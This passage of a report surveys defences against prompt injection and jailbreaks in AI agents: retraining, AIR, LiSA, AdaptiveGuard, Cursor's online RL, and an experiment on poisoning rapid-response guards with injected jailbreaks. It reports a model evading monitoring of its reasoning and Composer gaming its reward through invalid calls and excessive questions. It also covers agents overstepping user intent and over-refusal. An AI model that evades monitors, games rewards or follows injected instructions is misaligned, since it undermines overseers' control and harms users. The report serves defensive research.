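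Retraining can teach a model to recognize a broader pattern. In Gemini's training data, the wording of the attack, the tool and the private information varied, but the malicious instruction always arrived in retrieved content and conflicted with the user's request. A model that learns this pattern can apply it to wording it has never seen. It can also use the whole conversation to judge whether an action makes sense.

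*SecPO* (2026) provides some evidence of this kind of generalisation. The researchers estimated how an ideal model would respond to a text containing an injection, then trained their model to respond similarly. They combined this with adversarial training, in which the model trains on new attacks. Across three adaptive attacks, the adversarial training reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained to resist injections. The new training objective reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 compared with a standard objective. The model also resisted adaptive injections in images, which the researchers had not set out to prevent.

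Retraining doesn't always generalise so well. *PIPETTE* (2026) shows that training an agent on attacks from a model with a high success rate doesn't necessarily make the agent robust. One likely reason is that an attacker rewarded only for success can keep using the same few tricks, which would teach the agent little about other attacks. PIPETTE instead trains the attacker and the agent towards a single goal, the robustness of the final agent.

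Resistance to injections also doesn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than its predecessors at resisting injections, but OpenAI found it about as vulnerable to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. Astra improved at resisting both kinds of attack after OpenAI introduced new training techniques. In one jailbreak test, half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the improvement there is less likely to be due to overfitting.

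One filter Google DeepMind tested was a classifier that compared the user's request with the agent's response. It ignored the untrusted content, so an attacker couldn't easily manipulate it. The classifiers in that study performed only moderately well overall, but they can add protection to a retrained model.

### Why new weights take longer

Sangfor can retrain its small guardrail in about six hours because it performs only one task. An agent's model also has to write, code, search and use tools, and any change to its weights could affect all of these abilities. The provider therefore has to generate attacks, train the model and repeat a large set of tests before release. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor just to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

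Providers often save changes to a model's weights for the next major version. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight weeks later. If an attack had been discovered shortly after the first release, retraining the model against it might have taken that long to reach users, unless OpenAI issued an interim checkpoint as it had for Atlas. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reduced the success rate to below 10% in GPT-5.6 Sol, several versions later.

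For this reason, OpenAI keeps some rules outside the weights. Its agents follow a confirmation policy that specifies when they must ask the user before acting, such as before making a purchase. OpenAI trains the models to follow such policies in general but puts the current policy in the system message, partly so it can change the rules quickly if a problem appears.

Tests in simulated workplaces show how the two approaches combine. OpenAI gave its models ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, and counted how often they caused unintended harm:

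| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data theft or leaks | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate, but Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it. Adding the policy to Astra still reduced unauthorised transactions but made little difference to data leaks. An operator could therefore use instructions for immediate protection while waiting for a better model.

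### Over-refusal and lost abilities

The easiest way for a model to resist injections is to do less. For example, an agent that refuses every task involving email can't be hijacked by a malicious email.

The training data can cause a subtler form of over-refusal. If the developer trains the model only on emails with malicious instructions, it may learn to ignore all instructions in emails. The office assistant might then ignore the steps in an email from the accountants, even when an employee has asked it to carry them out. The training data should therefore also include harmless instructions that the user has asked the agent to follow.

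To avoid the problem, Google DeepMind trained Gemini to complete the user's task instead of refusing when it met an injection, and OpenAI rewards GPT-Red's defenders for finishing their work. *PIPETTE* adds self-distillation, in which the model learns partly from its own outputs, to preserve its usefulness on ordinary tasks. The paper also treats performance during an attack as a separate requirement, because if an agent stopped work at every injection, anyone could disrupt it with an email.

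The published results are mostly encouraging. Earlier studies often found that adversarial training caused a small but noticeable loss of ability. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model scored 1392 on LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers, and matched other leading models at its launch. This score is weak evidence about agents, because people on the site mostly judge chat answers. Comparing the same model with and without adversarial training on tasks that involve tools would be more informative.

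Making a model more resistant to attack doesn't have to make it less willing to help. In *SecPO*, the defended model was about as useful as the undefended one on nine benchmarks covering tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics. OpenAI also reports that GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 more robust without affecting its normal abilities, and that it tested specifically for over-refusal, but its announcement gives no scores for this. OpenAI found that Astra refused unnecessarily less often than GPT-5.6 and responded more safely to harmful requests.

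Other behaviour did get slightly worse. OpenAI had previously relied on cautious instructions to stop its coding agents from overwriting users' data. It trained GPT-5.6 to be cautious without those instructions so that the model could work more independently. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but equally good on a combined measure of avoiding them and finishing the task. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 also went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, for example by taking actions nobody had requested, although this remained rare.

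OpenAI doesn't attribute these changes to its training against prompt injections. It changes many things between versions, and as GPT-4o's flattery showed, changes that each look harmless can together cause a regression. A company that wants only the security improvement usually has to accept the rest of the new model.

To check for side effects before release, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the results automatically. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this method predicted that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that prohibited responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the increase acceptable. The method can detect small changes in ordinary conversations, but because it tests only one reply per conversation, it would miss a fault that develops over a long task with tools.

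Astra has a regression that could make future repairs harder. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol can and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra in tests to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The Atlas loop uses the agent's reasoning to improve attacks, and OpenAI's monitors use it to detect misconduct, so both could become less effective if the reasoning contains less information about what the agent is doing.

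## Learning during deployment: AIR, LiSA and AdaptiveGuard

New weights for an agent's main model can take weeks to reach users. Some researchers have built systems that adapt within minutes or days by changing something smaller while the agent stays in service. AIR writes a new rule after each incident, LiSA turns users' complaints into policies for a guardrail, and AdaptiveGuard makes small changes to a guardrail's weights. So far their developers have reported only experiments. The company behind the coding tool Cursor continuously retrains its commercial agent's main model to improve the product, not to respond to attacks.

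### A new rule after each incident

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe software that takes an agent through detection, containment, recovery and prevention without waiting for a person. The name stands for Agent Incident Response. A developer first writes rules that define what counts as an incident. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, a condition to check and a remedy. In AIR's language, a rule for the office assistant could look like this (the example is invented):

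```
rule @payroll_sent_outside
trigger send_mail
check
  a payroll file has gone to an address outside the company.
remediate
  cancel any messages still queued for that address,
  then alert the administrator.
end
```

The keywords have a fixed meaning, but the condition and the remedy are written in plain English, which the agent's own language model interprets. After each tool call, AIR selects the rules triggered by that tool. The agent then inspects its surroundings, the tool's result and its own recent steps to decide whether the condition holds. If it does, the agent uses its tools to carry out the remedy and abandons the original task.

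AIR then gives the agent a record of the incident and has it write a guardrail rule against similar incidents. From then on, AIR checks each of the agent's plans against the guardrail rules before the agent acts, and blocks any plan that matches one. In the office, the rule above would react only after the payroll files had left. The main benefit would come from the guardrail rule that followed, which might block any plan to send payroll files outside the company.

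One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to write a good rule from a single incident. A user asks a coding agent to tidy a project directory and report on the system's configuration, and the agent copies the computer's list of user accounts into an unprotected folder. AIR has the agent delete the copy, and the new guardrail rule blocks plans to copy files from system directories into users' folders. This rule is broader than the incident and could cause a regression, because many system files are harmless. It also overfits to the attack, because it wouldn't stop the agent from copying a secret key stored somewhere else.

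### How well AIR worked

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three GPT-5 agents: one that wrote and ran code (750 risky tasks), one that controlled a simulated household robot (250) and one that used a web browser (210). They counted only the tasks in which the agent caused an incident. They first used rules they had written by hand for the risks in each test collection. They then had GPT-5 write the rules from a description of the agent, three sample rules and some examples of risky tasks, and used those rules without correcting them.

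The table gives each result as a share of all incidents, worked out from the published counts and percentages.

| Agent | Author of the rules | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Developers | 567 | 95.6% | – | 94.4% |
| Code | GPT-5 | 557 | 84.6% | – | 91.0% |
| Household robot | Developers | 143 | 100% | 93.7% | 96.5% |
| Household robot | GPT-5 | 149 | 96.0% | 85.2% | 86.6% |
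| Browser | Developers | 47 | 93.6% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Browser | GPT-5 | 44 | 88.6% | 75.0% | 79.5% |

The table has no repair rate for the code agent because most of its incidents, such as posting a sensitive file online, were irreversible. With the developers' rules, 445 of the 567 incidents were irreversible, and AIR repaired the other 122. For an agent that runs code, AIR therefore mainly helps by preventing future incidents.

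GPT-5's rules were usable but clearly worse, especially for the browser agent. Some were too specific, such as a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which would miss other dangerous objects. Others were so vague that they could flag harmless cooking, and some prescribed impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues recommend that a person check and correct generated rules. But AIR also uses a language model to write the guardrail rules it adds after an incident, and it applies them without review.

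Without the prepared remedies, the agent had to work out its own, and the repair rate fell from 92% to 81% for the robot and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent. Repairs also took about 30% longer.

AIR raised no false alarms on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks. The household tasks were a good test because they closely resembled the dangerous ones. For example, the agent had to put a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. But with only 85 tasks in total, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. The browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks, so it may often have failed before reaching a step that could have caused a false alarm. The researchers counted harmless tasks that AIR flagged as incidents, but gave no separate figure for harmless plans that the new guardrail rules blocked.

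To see whether those rules prevented further incidents, the researchers ran a sample of tasks three times, and AIR added or refined rules along the way:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrail rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules prevented 54 incidents, so a typical rule covered several tasks. But each round repeated the same tasks, and nobody rewrote them to get around the rules, so the later rounds were similar to replaying the original attack after a fix.

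AIR's main advantage is speed. On average, the check took 7 to 12 seconds, the remedy 11 to 26 seconds, and writing the guardrail rule 36 to 94 seconds, so a new rule was in place within about one to two minutes of the harmful action. But the checks made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing this delay by running a simple filter first or by running the checks in parallel on a smaller model.

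AIR has two weaknesses that matter more in a real attack than in these tests. First, it responds only to incidents that an existing rule describes, and the researchers knew the categories of risk in advance. Second, it relies on the agent to judge its own actions. An email that has convinced the office assistant that the auditors need the payroll folder might also convince it, during the check, that nothing has gone wrong. The researchers acknowledge this dependence and suggest sending uncertain cases to a person or a separate checker. For prompt injection, a checker that never reads the suspicious email would be safer.

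### Turning complaints into policies

A developer can't always define an incident in advance, because the right decision may depend on an organisation's own customs. For example, colleagues can usually share routine information, but not a client's insurance details with someone who doesn't need them. In *LiSA* (Lifelong Safety Adaptation), Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) at Google and Seoul National University describe a way for a guardrail to learn such distinctions from its users.

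LiSA's guardrail is a language model that allows or refuses each action, and its weights never change. When a user reports a wrong decision, LiSA stores the case with the corrected answer. At the end of each day, a more capable model turns that day's reports into at most three general policies, leaving out names and other details. LiSA merges policies with similar meanings from different days. When a new request arrives, LiSA adds the most relevant policies to the guardrail's context, so each policy is in effect a prompt patch applied only where it seems relevant.

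The general wording lets LiSA learn from a few reports. One policy in the experiments allowed people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as a conference schedule. The guardrail could apply this policy to a profession that no report had mentioned.

General policies work badly where similar cases need different answers. LiSA therefore groups the reported cases by meaning and looks for groups with conflicting answers. For each such group, it writes a pair of local rules that describe what separates the cases. In one group, somebody mentions that another person attended a public lecture. Sharing this was usually appropriate if the lecture was an interfaith event, but not if it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. The guardrail receives these rules along with the number of cases for and against each one.

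### How much evidence a policy needs

A general policy based on one mistaken report could cause many wrong decisions, so LiSA withholds each policy until it has enough support. It estimates how often the policy is right by counting the reports that agree with it, *s*, and those that contradict it, *c*. LiSA treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any reports arrive, so the policy's accuracy then follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *c*. As a cautious estimate, LiSA takes the 5th percentile of this distribution, and it uses the policy only if that value is at least 0.55.

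When no report contradicts the policy, the calculation is simple:

cautious estimate = 0.05^(1 / (*s* + 1))

A policy with one supporting report and no contradictions scores 0.22. With four supporting reports it scores 0.549, just below the threshold, and with five it scores 0.61. A policy with one contradiction needs about seven supporting reports to pass the threshold, and a policy with five contradictions needs about 15. A plain percentage would give a policy a perfect score after one supporting report, the same as after 50.

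If no general policy passes the threshold and no local rule is relevant, the guardrail decides as it did before LiSA. Local rules don't have to pass it, because they are meant to give the guardrail conflicting evidence.

The threshold is less strict than it appears because a new LiSA policy starts with one supporting report for every case that day with the same corrected answer, even if the case concerned a different subject. Suppose users report seven wrongly refused requests and one wrongly allowed request, all on different subjects. Any new policy that allows something would start with seven supporting reports and one contradiction, which is enough to take effect immediately. Counting only reports on the policy's own subject would fix this, but policies would then take longer to qualify.

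A policy only slightly better than chance can also pass, because 0.55 is a low accuracy for a security decision. Kim and colleagues recommend this figure only as a starting point, which operators should adjust to the quality of their reports and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When the reports are wrong

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulations using three sets of cases on privacy and harmful agent actions. The guardrail judged 50 or 60 requests a day for five to ten days. At the end of each day, LiSA received the right answer for every request the guardrail had misjudged. They measured performance on separate cases by averaging the F1 scores for allowing and refusing. They then repeated the test after randomly reversing some of the reported answers.

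| Method | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases only | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General policies only, no threshold | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General policies worked better than stored cases when every report was right, but wrong reports degraded them more, because a wrong policy can affect many requests while a wrong stored case affects only similar ones. LiSA kept about two-thirds of its improvement even when a fifth of the reports were wrong.

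The threshold explains much of this. Without it, LiSA scored 0.959 with correct reports, almost as high as with it, but only 0.854 when 20% of the reports were wrong. Local rules mattered more when the reports were correct, and removing them lowered the score to 0.931.

The simulated mistakes were random and independent, which makes them relatively easy to outvote. A real department might misunderstand a company rule and send dozens of matching wrong reports, and an attacker could send such reports deliberately.

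The simulation also reported every mistake, which real users are unlikely to do. They notice when a guardrail blocks their work, but they may never learn that it let private data out. The employee whose assistant forwarded the payroll files received a correct list of invoices and had no reason to complain. LiSA could therefore receive mostly reports of wrongful refusals and gradually become too permissive. It lets an operator set a higher threshold for policies that allow actions than for those that refuse them, which should help, but Kim and colleagues did not establish how well this works.

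The model that writes the policies also has to be capable. LiSA's score fell from 0.962 to 0.915 when the much smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote them instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A badly written policy can affect decisions for days, so it makes sense to use a strong model to write policies and a cheaper one as the guardrail. The stronger model runs only when users report mistakes, and it writes about 2,300 tokens per report.

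### Updating a guardrail one prompt at a time

AdaptiveGuard does change weights. The guardrail uses GPT-2, an old model with only 137 million parameters, to classify each prompt as safe or unsafe. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that had replaced the fixed menus of its customer-service assistant with a language model.

AdaptiveGuard also measures how unfamiliar the prompt is. It represents the prompt as a point, using numbers from inside the model, and calculates its distance from the centres of the known safe and unsafe prompts, adjusting for how widely ordinary prompts vary. If the distance to the nearer centre is greater than for 99% of the training prompts, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes only a small set of numbers added to the model. Each update takes about 0.6 seconds.

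The researchers tested the guardrail on ten known types of jailbreak. For each type, they updated it with one prompt at a time and measured how many of 50 other prompts it blocked. The guardrail reached its best result after a median of two updates (range: two to 38). Llama Guard, updated the same way, needed a median of four.

AdaptiveGuard learned fastest from jailbreaks that wrap each request in a fixed template, and more slowly from requests in Zulu or in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Prompts built on the same template share most of their wording, so learning to recognise one template from two examples doesn't show that the guardrail would recognise a rewritten version.

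Every update in the test used a prompt that the researchers already knew was an attack, but in deployment an unfamiliar prompt may be harmless. The detector flagged about 95% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, but more than half of the prompts in that test were attacks. The figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 ordinary prompts and ten attacks would flag about 350 harmless prompts and at most ten attacks. If it labelled all of them unsafe and trained on them, it would mostly learn to block unusual but harmless prompts.

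Long messages might be especially likely to cause false alarms. Yang and colleagues limited the ordinary training prompts to fewer than 100 characters, to match typical customer questions. Many jailbreaks are much longer, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise length. A customer's three-paragraph message about a disputed toll could look as unfamiliar to it as an attack. An operator would need a person or another classifier to label flagged prompts before the guardrail trained on them, so updates would take considerably longer than 0.6 seconds.

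### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network abruptly loses earlier abilities as it trains on new data. The same weights support both old and new abilities, so a change that helps with one task can damage another. This severe form of regression is a particular danger for a system that keeps training on the latest attack.

In the main test, the updates barely changed AdaptiveGuard's performance on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts. Its median F1 score on these prompts was 85% after the updates and never moved by more than about 0.4 points during training. When the researchers let training change all the weights instead of using LoRA, the score was 80%. LoRA blocked slightly fewer test attacks, an average of 99% compared with 100% for full training.

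For that test, the researchers started with a fresh copy of the guardrail for each type of jailbreak. In a more realistic test, one copy learned all ten types in sequence. It blocked 100% of the test attacks, or 98% if the researchers stopped training on each type once the blocking rate reached 95%. But they describe testing the guardrail after each update on the type of attack it was then learning, so the result doesn't clearly show whether it could still block the first type after learning the tenth. They also report no score on ordinary prompts for this test. Sangfor's approach of retraining from the base model on all past threats is slower but protects better against forgetting.

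AIR and LiSA avoid catastrophic forgetting because they don't change the model's weights, but they can still lose earlier protection. AIR sometimes revises an existing guardrail rule after a new incident, and the revised rule may no longer stop the earlier incident. LiSA keeps all past reports and rebuilds its set of policies each day, so new lessons should not erase old ones. But it gives the guardrail at most two general policies and two local rules per request. As the collection grows, a newer policy could take the place of an older one that would have been more useful.

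### Attacks that look ordinary

AdaptiveGuard does not update when a prompt looks familiar, even if it misclassified the prompt. An attack in everyday language can therefore succeed repeatedly without triggering an update, as two of the threats did in Sangfor's test.

The same gap would matter for an agent, since many prompt injections read like ordinary requests. A detector of strange text is most useful against encoded messages and elaborate templates, which are also the easiest attacks for a person to find in the logs.

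Sangfor tries to close the gap by comparing the meaning of conversations with that of its training data (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). The software groups conversations on unfamiliar subjects, and when a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new kind of harm. This can reveal an unfamiliar subject discussed in plain language, but it would miss a rare attack or one on a familiar subject.

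AIR avoids the problem by checking what the agent has done. If a rule checks whether a payroll file has left the company, it doesn't matter how normal the email looked. LiSA doesn't need strange wording either, but somebody has to notice the mistake and report it. For agents, checking consequences is probably the most reliable way to trigger an update, if the operator can list the consequences that matter.

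### Training an agent on its users' reactions

The developers of Cursor, a coding tool, have also updated their agent's main model several times a day. Cursor was renamed Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The updates were product improvements, not incident responses, but they show how fast such a process can run and how it can go wrong.

The company began in 2025 with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it with reinforcement learning, or RL, on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

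0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

This kind of training needs reactions to the current version of the model, because older data comes from an earlier version's choices. Cursor therefore had to release new versions constantly. With more than 400 million requests a day, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next.

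In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Composer, Cursor's agent that edits files and runs commands. They say Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, it collected billions of tokens from users' sessions, converted users' reactions into rewards, adjusted all the model's weights, and tested for regressions before release. In a comparison between groups of users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%.

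The training also produced behaviour that earned rewards without helping users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so when the model was likely to fail a task, it could avoid the penalty by making an invalid call. Training reinforced this behaviour. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

Another, less obvious fault was that Composer could avoid a bad score by asking a question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged excessive ones, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

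Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, because people who need working code will complain. This is reasonable for a coding tool, where a bad edit often causes a visible fault, but it is much less reassuring for security. The employee with the invoices would probably have been satisfied with the hijacked assistant, and training on that reaction would have rewarded the theft. To use this process after an attack, a company would have to identify the hijacked sessions separately, mark them as failures, and give them enough weight to affect training among billions of ordinary tokens.

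### Approving and undoing changes

The developers say little about how to reverse a bad update, so the third column below shows what each design makes possible.

| System | Who approves a change | How an operator could reverse it | How it keeps old knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR | Nobody; a new guardrail rule takes effect automatically | Delete the rule | Fixed weights and stored rules |
| LiSA | Nobody; a general policy needs enough supporting reports | Remove the bad reports and rebuild the policies | Fixed weights and a store of all reports |
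| AdaptiveGuard | Nobody; an unfamiliar prompt triggers an update | Restore a saved copy of the added numbers | Original weights unchanged |
| Composer | Cursor releases a version that passes its tests | Redeploy an earlier version | Tests for regressions before release |

AIR's changes are the easiest to undo because each is a short rule that a person can read. The operator still has to find which rule is blocking legitimate work, so the software should record the rule's name whenever it stops a plan. With LiSA, one bad report may affect several policies, because the model writes them from all of a day's reports together. Removing the report would mean rewriting that day's policies and merging them again with those from other days.

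AdaptiveGuard's updates all change the same added parameters, so to undo a bad update, an operator would have to restore a saved copy and lose the good updates made since. An operator who had kept the prompts and could tell which were bad could then retrain the saved copy on the good ones. At 0.6 seconds each, 500 prompts would take about five minutes.

An operator could reasonably let a guardrail rule from AIR take effect at once and have someone review it the next day, because the rule can only block a plan. A bad rule may stop useful work, but it can't let the agent do anything new. A LiSA policy may allow an action that the guardrail would otherwise refuse, and a bad one could expose private data before anyone reviewed it. A person should approve such policies before they take effect, even if this delays them by a day.

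## Poisoning the update process: the attack on Rapid Response

Anyone who reviews a new rule or policy after an incident has to consider that somebody may have caused the incident in order to influence the update. Every method that learns from attacks gets some of its training data from attackers. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that work on guardrails that keep retraining on new attacks has not resolved the safety of this data.

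In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how vulnerable rapid response, the method that Peng and colleagues proposed and Anthropic adopted, is to poisoning. They built their own copy of the system. In it, a language model generates variants of observed jailbreaks (proliferation), and a guard trains on them. With a few corrupted jailbreaks, they made the guard block nearly all harmless questions on a chosen subject, or miss most harmful requests that had a chosen feature.

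### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this experiment has no access to the developer's systems, so they can't edit the harmless training examples or change any labels. They can only submit jailbreaks and wait for the developer to collect them. Each jailbreak must work, because otherwise the developer would have no reason to keep it.

The weak point is the model that generates the variants. It has to read every jailbreak, so it may follow instructions inside one, just as the office assistant followed instructions in an invoice email. Each corrupted jailbreak contained a prompt injection that made the generating model write harmless text the attacker had chosen. The developer's software then labelled that text as an attack and trained the guard on it.

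Checking that submissions are genuine jailbreaks doesn't help, because the corrupted ones are genuine too. An automated judge rated 97% of them as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

### How 18 submissions become 60 training examples

The defender in the experiment had collected 300 jailbreaks for each of three published strategies. The generating model turned each set of 300 into 1,000 training examples, and the researchers added 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, for a total of 6,000. The attacker corrupted 18 of the 300 jailbreaks for one strategy:

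18 × (1,000 / 300) = 60 training examples, or 1% of 6,000

The software uses some jailbreaks three times and others four, so the exact number would be between 54 and 72 if every injection worked. Some injections fail, so the true share is usually lower.

The paper's impact statement describes one submission growing into hundreds of poisoned examples, which contradicts this arithmetic. That growth could still happen if the developer had very few jailbreaks to work from. In the hardest test in RapidResponseBench, the defender tried 1,000 times to generate variants from a single example, so corrupting that example could have affected every attempt. An attacker therefore has the most influence when a developer responds to the first report of a new jailbreak.

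### Blocking harmless requests

Huang and colleagues trained Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard from Meta. Versions of Google's Gemini generated the variants, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused the task. With a target of 1% poisoned data, the guard blocked these shares of harmless questions:

| Kind of question the attacker targeted | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 100% |
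| Professional law | 98% |
| Econometrics | 96% |
| International law | 75% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| High-school biology | 47% |

Guards trained on clean data blocked almost none of these questions. The damage was usually narrow. In the tests on academic subjects, the poisoned guards blocked an average of 4.7% of questions on subjects the attacker had not targeted. But when the attacker targeted econometrics, the effect spread to related subjects such as machine learning.

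An attacker could also target a company. In one test, the guard blocked 98% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude, but under 1% of ordinary WildChat queries. Most of this effect came from the prompt injection. When the researchers worked the product's name into the jailbreaks without the injection, the guard blocked only 6% to 9.5% of the targeted questions.

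A narrow attack is hard to notice in an overall false positive rate. If one harmless prompt in 200 concerns professional law, blocking 98% of those prompts would raise the overall rate by only about half a percentage point. The developer might also mistake the damage for an ordinary regression, since proliferation increased wrongful blocking of biology questions in Anthropic's own test, without any attacker.

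A broader attack would be more obvious. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the guard blocked 39% to 50% of general harmless queries, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% after clean training. No company could keep using such a guard for long, but removing it would also remove protection against the new jailbreaks.

### Missing harmful requests

Making the guard miss attacks is harder, because the attacker can influence only the examples labelled as attacks and can't teach the guard that something is safe by adding it to the safe examples. Huang and colleagues still made the guard treat a harmless feature of a text, such as its subject or style, as a sign of safety. Someone who knew the feature could then include it in a harmful request to get past the guard.

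The researchers tried three features, again with about 1% of the data poisoned. In most tests, the guard missed 87% to 98% of general harmful requests that carried the feature, though a short version of one feature reached just 73%. For the feature with the 87% result, guards trained on clean data missed 6% of the same requests. The effect also carried over to new wording. In one test, the guard missed 98% of harmful requests containing a paraphrase that never appeared in training.

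The attack worked less well on requests that already used a jailbreak. The short version let through 22% to 66% of jailbreaks from two strategies but none of those written in cipher. Because the guard had just trained on these strategies, the attack could still undo part of the update's intended repair.

The developer might not notice the poisoning. The researchers trained each guard until it reached at least 90% accuracy on validation examples of all three strategies, so a poisoned guard could pass an ordinary test and fail only when the feature was present.

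The attack also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller Meta model, when the researchers bypassed proliferation and put poisoned examples directly into the training data. An outsider doesn't have that access and would still have to go through the generating model.

### Screening and a more resistant generator

The researchers tested two defences. In the first, another language model screened each submission before the generating model read it. The screening model missed 10.3% of the corrupted submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. The miss rate varied by attack and reached 24.1% for one aimed at coding requests.

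Screening at this level would make the attack much harder. Of 18 corrupted submissions, about two would get through and produce about six training examples. That is 0.1% of the total, well below the rates in the main experiments. To get 18 through, an attacker would have to send about 175, and the screen would flag nearly 160 of them. A developer who looked at the flagged submissions would probably realise somebody was attacking the system.

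Discarding a flagged submission is safer than repairing it. When the researchers tried to remove only the malicious part, 35% of the correctly flagged submissions came out empty and 56% still contained traces of the injection. Discarding every flagged submission would also throw out about 11 of every 300 genuine jailbreaks, which seems an acceptable loss.

The second defence replaced the generating model with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The new model did not follow the injected instructions, and the share of law questions wrongly blocked fell from 98% to 0%. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, though it covers only one subject and one of the two kinds of harm. A developer making the same change would also have to check that the guard still learned to recognise new jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues expect a specialised paraphrasing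 model to resist injections better than a frontier model but generate worse variants.

Both defences faced fixed, handwritten attacks. An attacker who could test many versions against the screen or the generating model would probably do better, as Nasr and colleagues did when they attacked 12 defences, including Meta SecAlign. The 10.3% and 0% are therefore best-case figures for the defender.

The experiment also used a research copy of rapid response, and Anthropic's production system may have further checks. The results show that the basic method is vulnerable, but not that anyone could poison Anthropic's classifiers with 18 submissions. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with Anthropic, and before publishing, the team informed the organisations it thought might be affected.

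### Speed, generalisation and resistance to poisoning

Huang and colleagues conclude more broadly in their impact statement that a rapid response system can't combine fast adaptation, strong generalisation and robustness to manipulated training data. The experiments suggest a tension between these aims but don't show that they are incompatible, since no experiment varies all three and the paper contains no proof.

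The case is strongest for generalisation, because a guard that learns from a few jailbreaks has to apply what it learns to wording it has never seen. The same ability extended the hidden feature to new paraphrases. A guard that memorised exact strings would be harder to poison in this way, but it would miss most variants of a real attack.

The connection with speed is less direct. A developer who waited a month and then trained on the same 18 corrupted submissions would get the same poisoned guard. Waiting helps only if the developer uses the time to check submissions or collect more from other people. Some useful checks take little time. Automated screening needs one extra model call per submission, and replacing the generating model need not add a step.

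Researchers could test the claim by giving the defender one hour, one day or one week to respond, with realistic checks for each deadline. They would then measure how well each guard detected unseen variants and how much damage an adaptive attacker could do. Until someone runs this test, developers should treat the three-way conflict as a plausible warning, not as a reason to give up on any of the aims.

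### Malicious ratings

User ratings, like jailbreak reports, can change a model. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training in 2025, and *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a malicious user could do with such ratings. The user writes prompts that make the model sometimes state a falsehood, then rates the false answers highly. The user can't write the model's answers or change anyone else's ratings.

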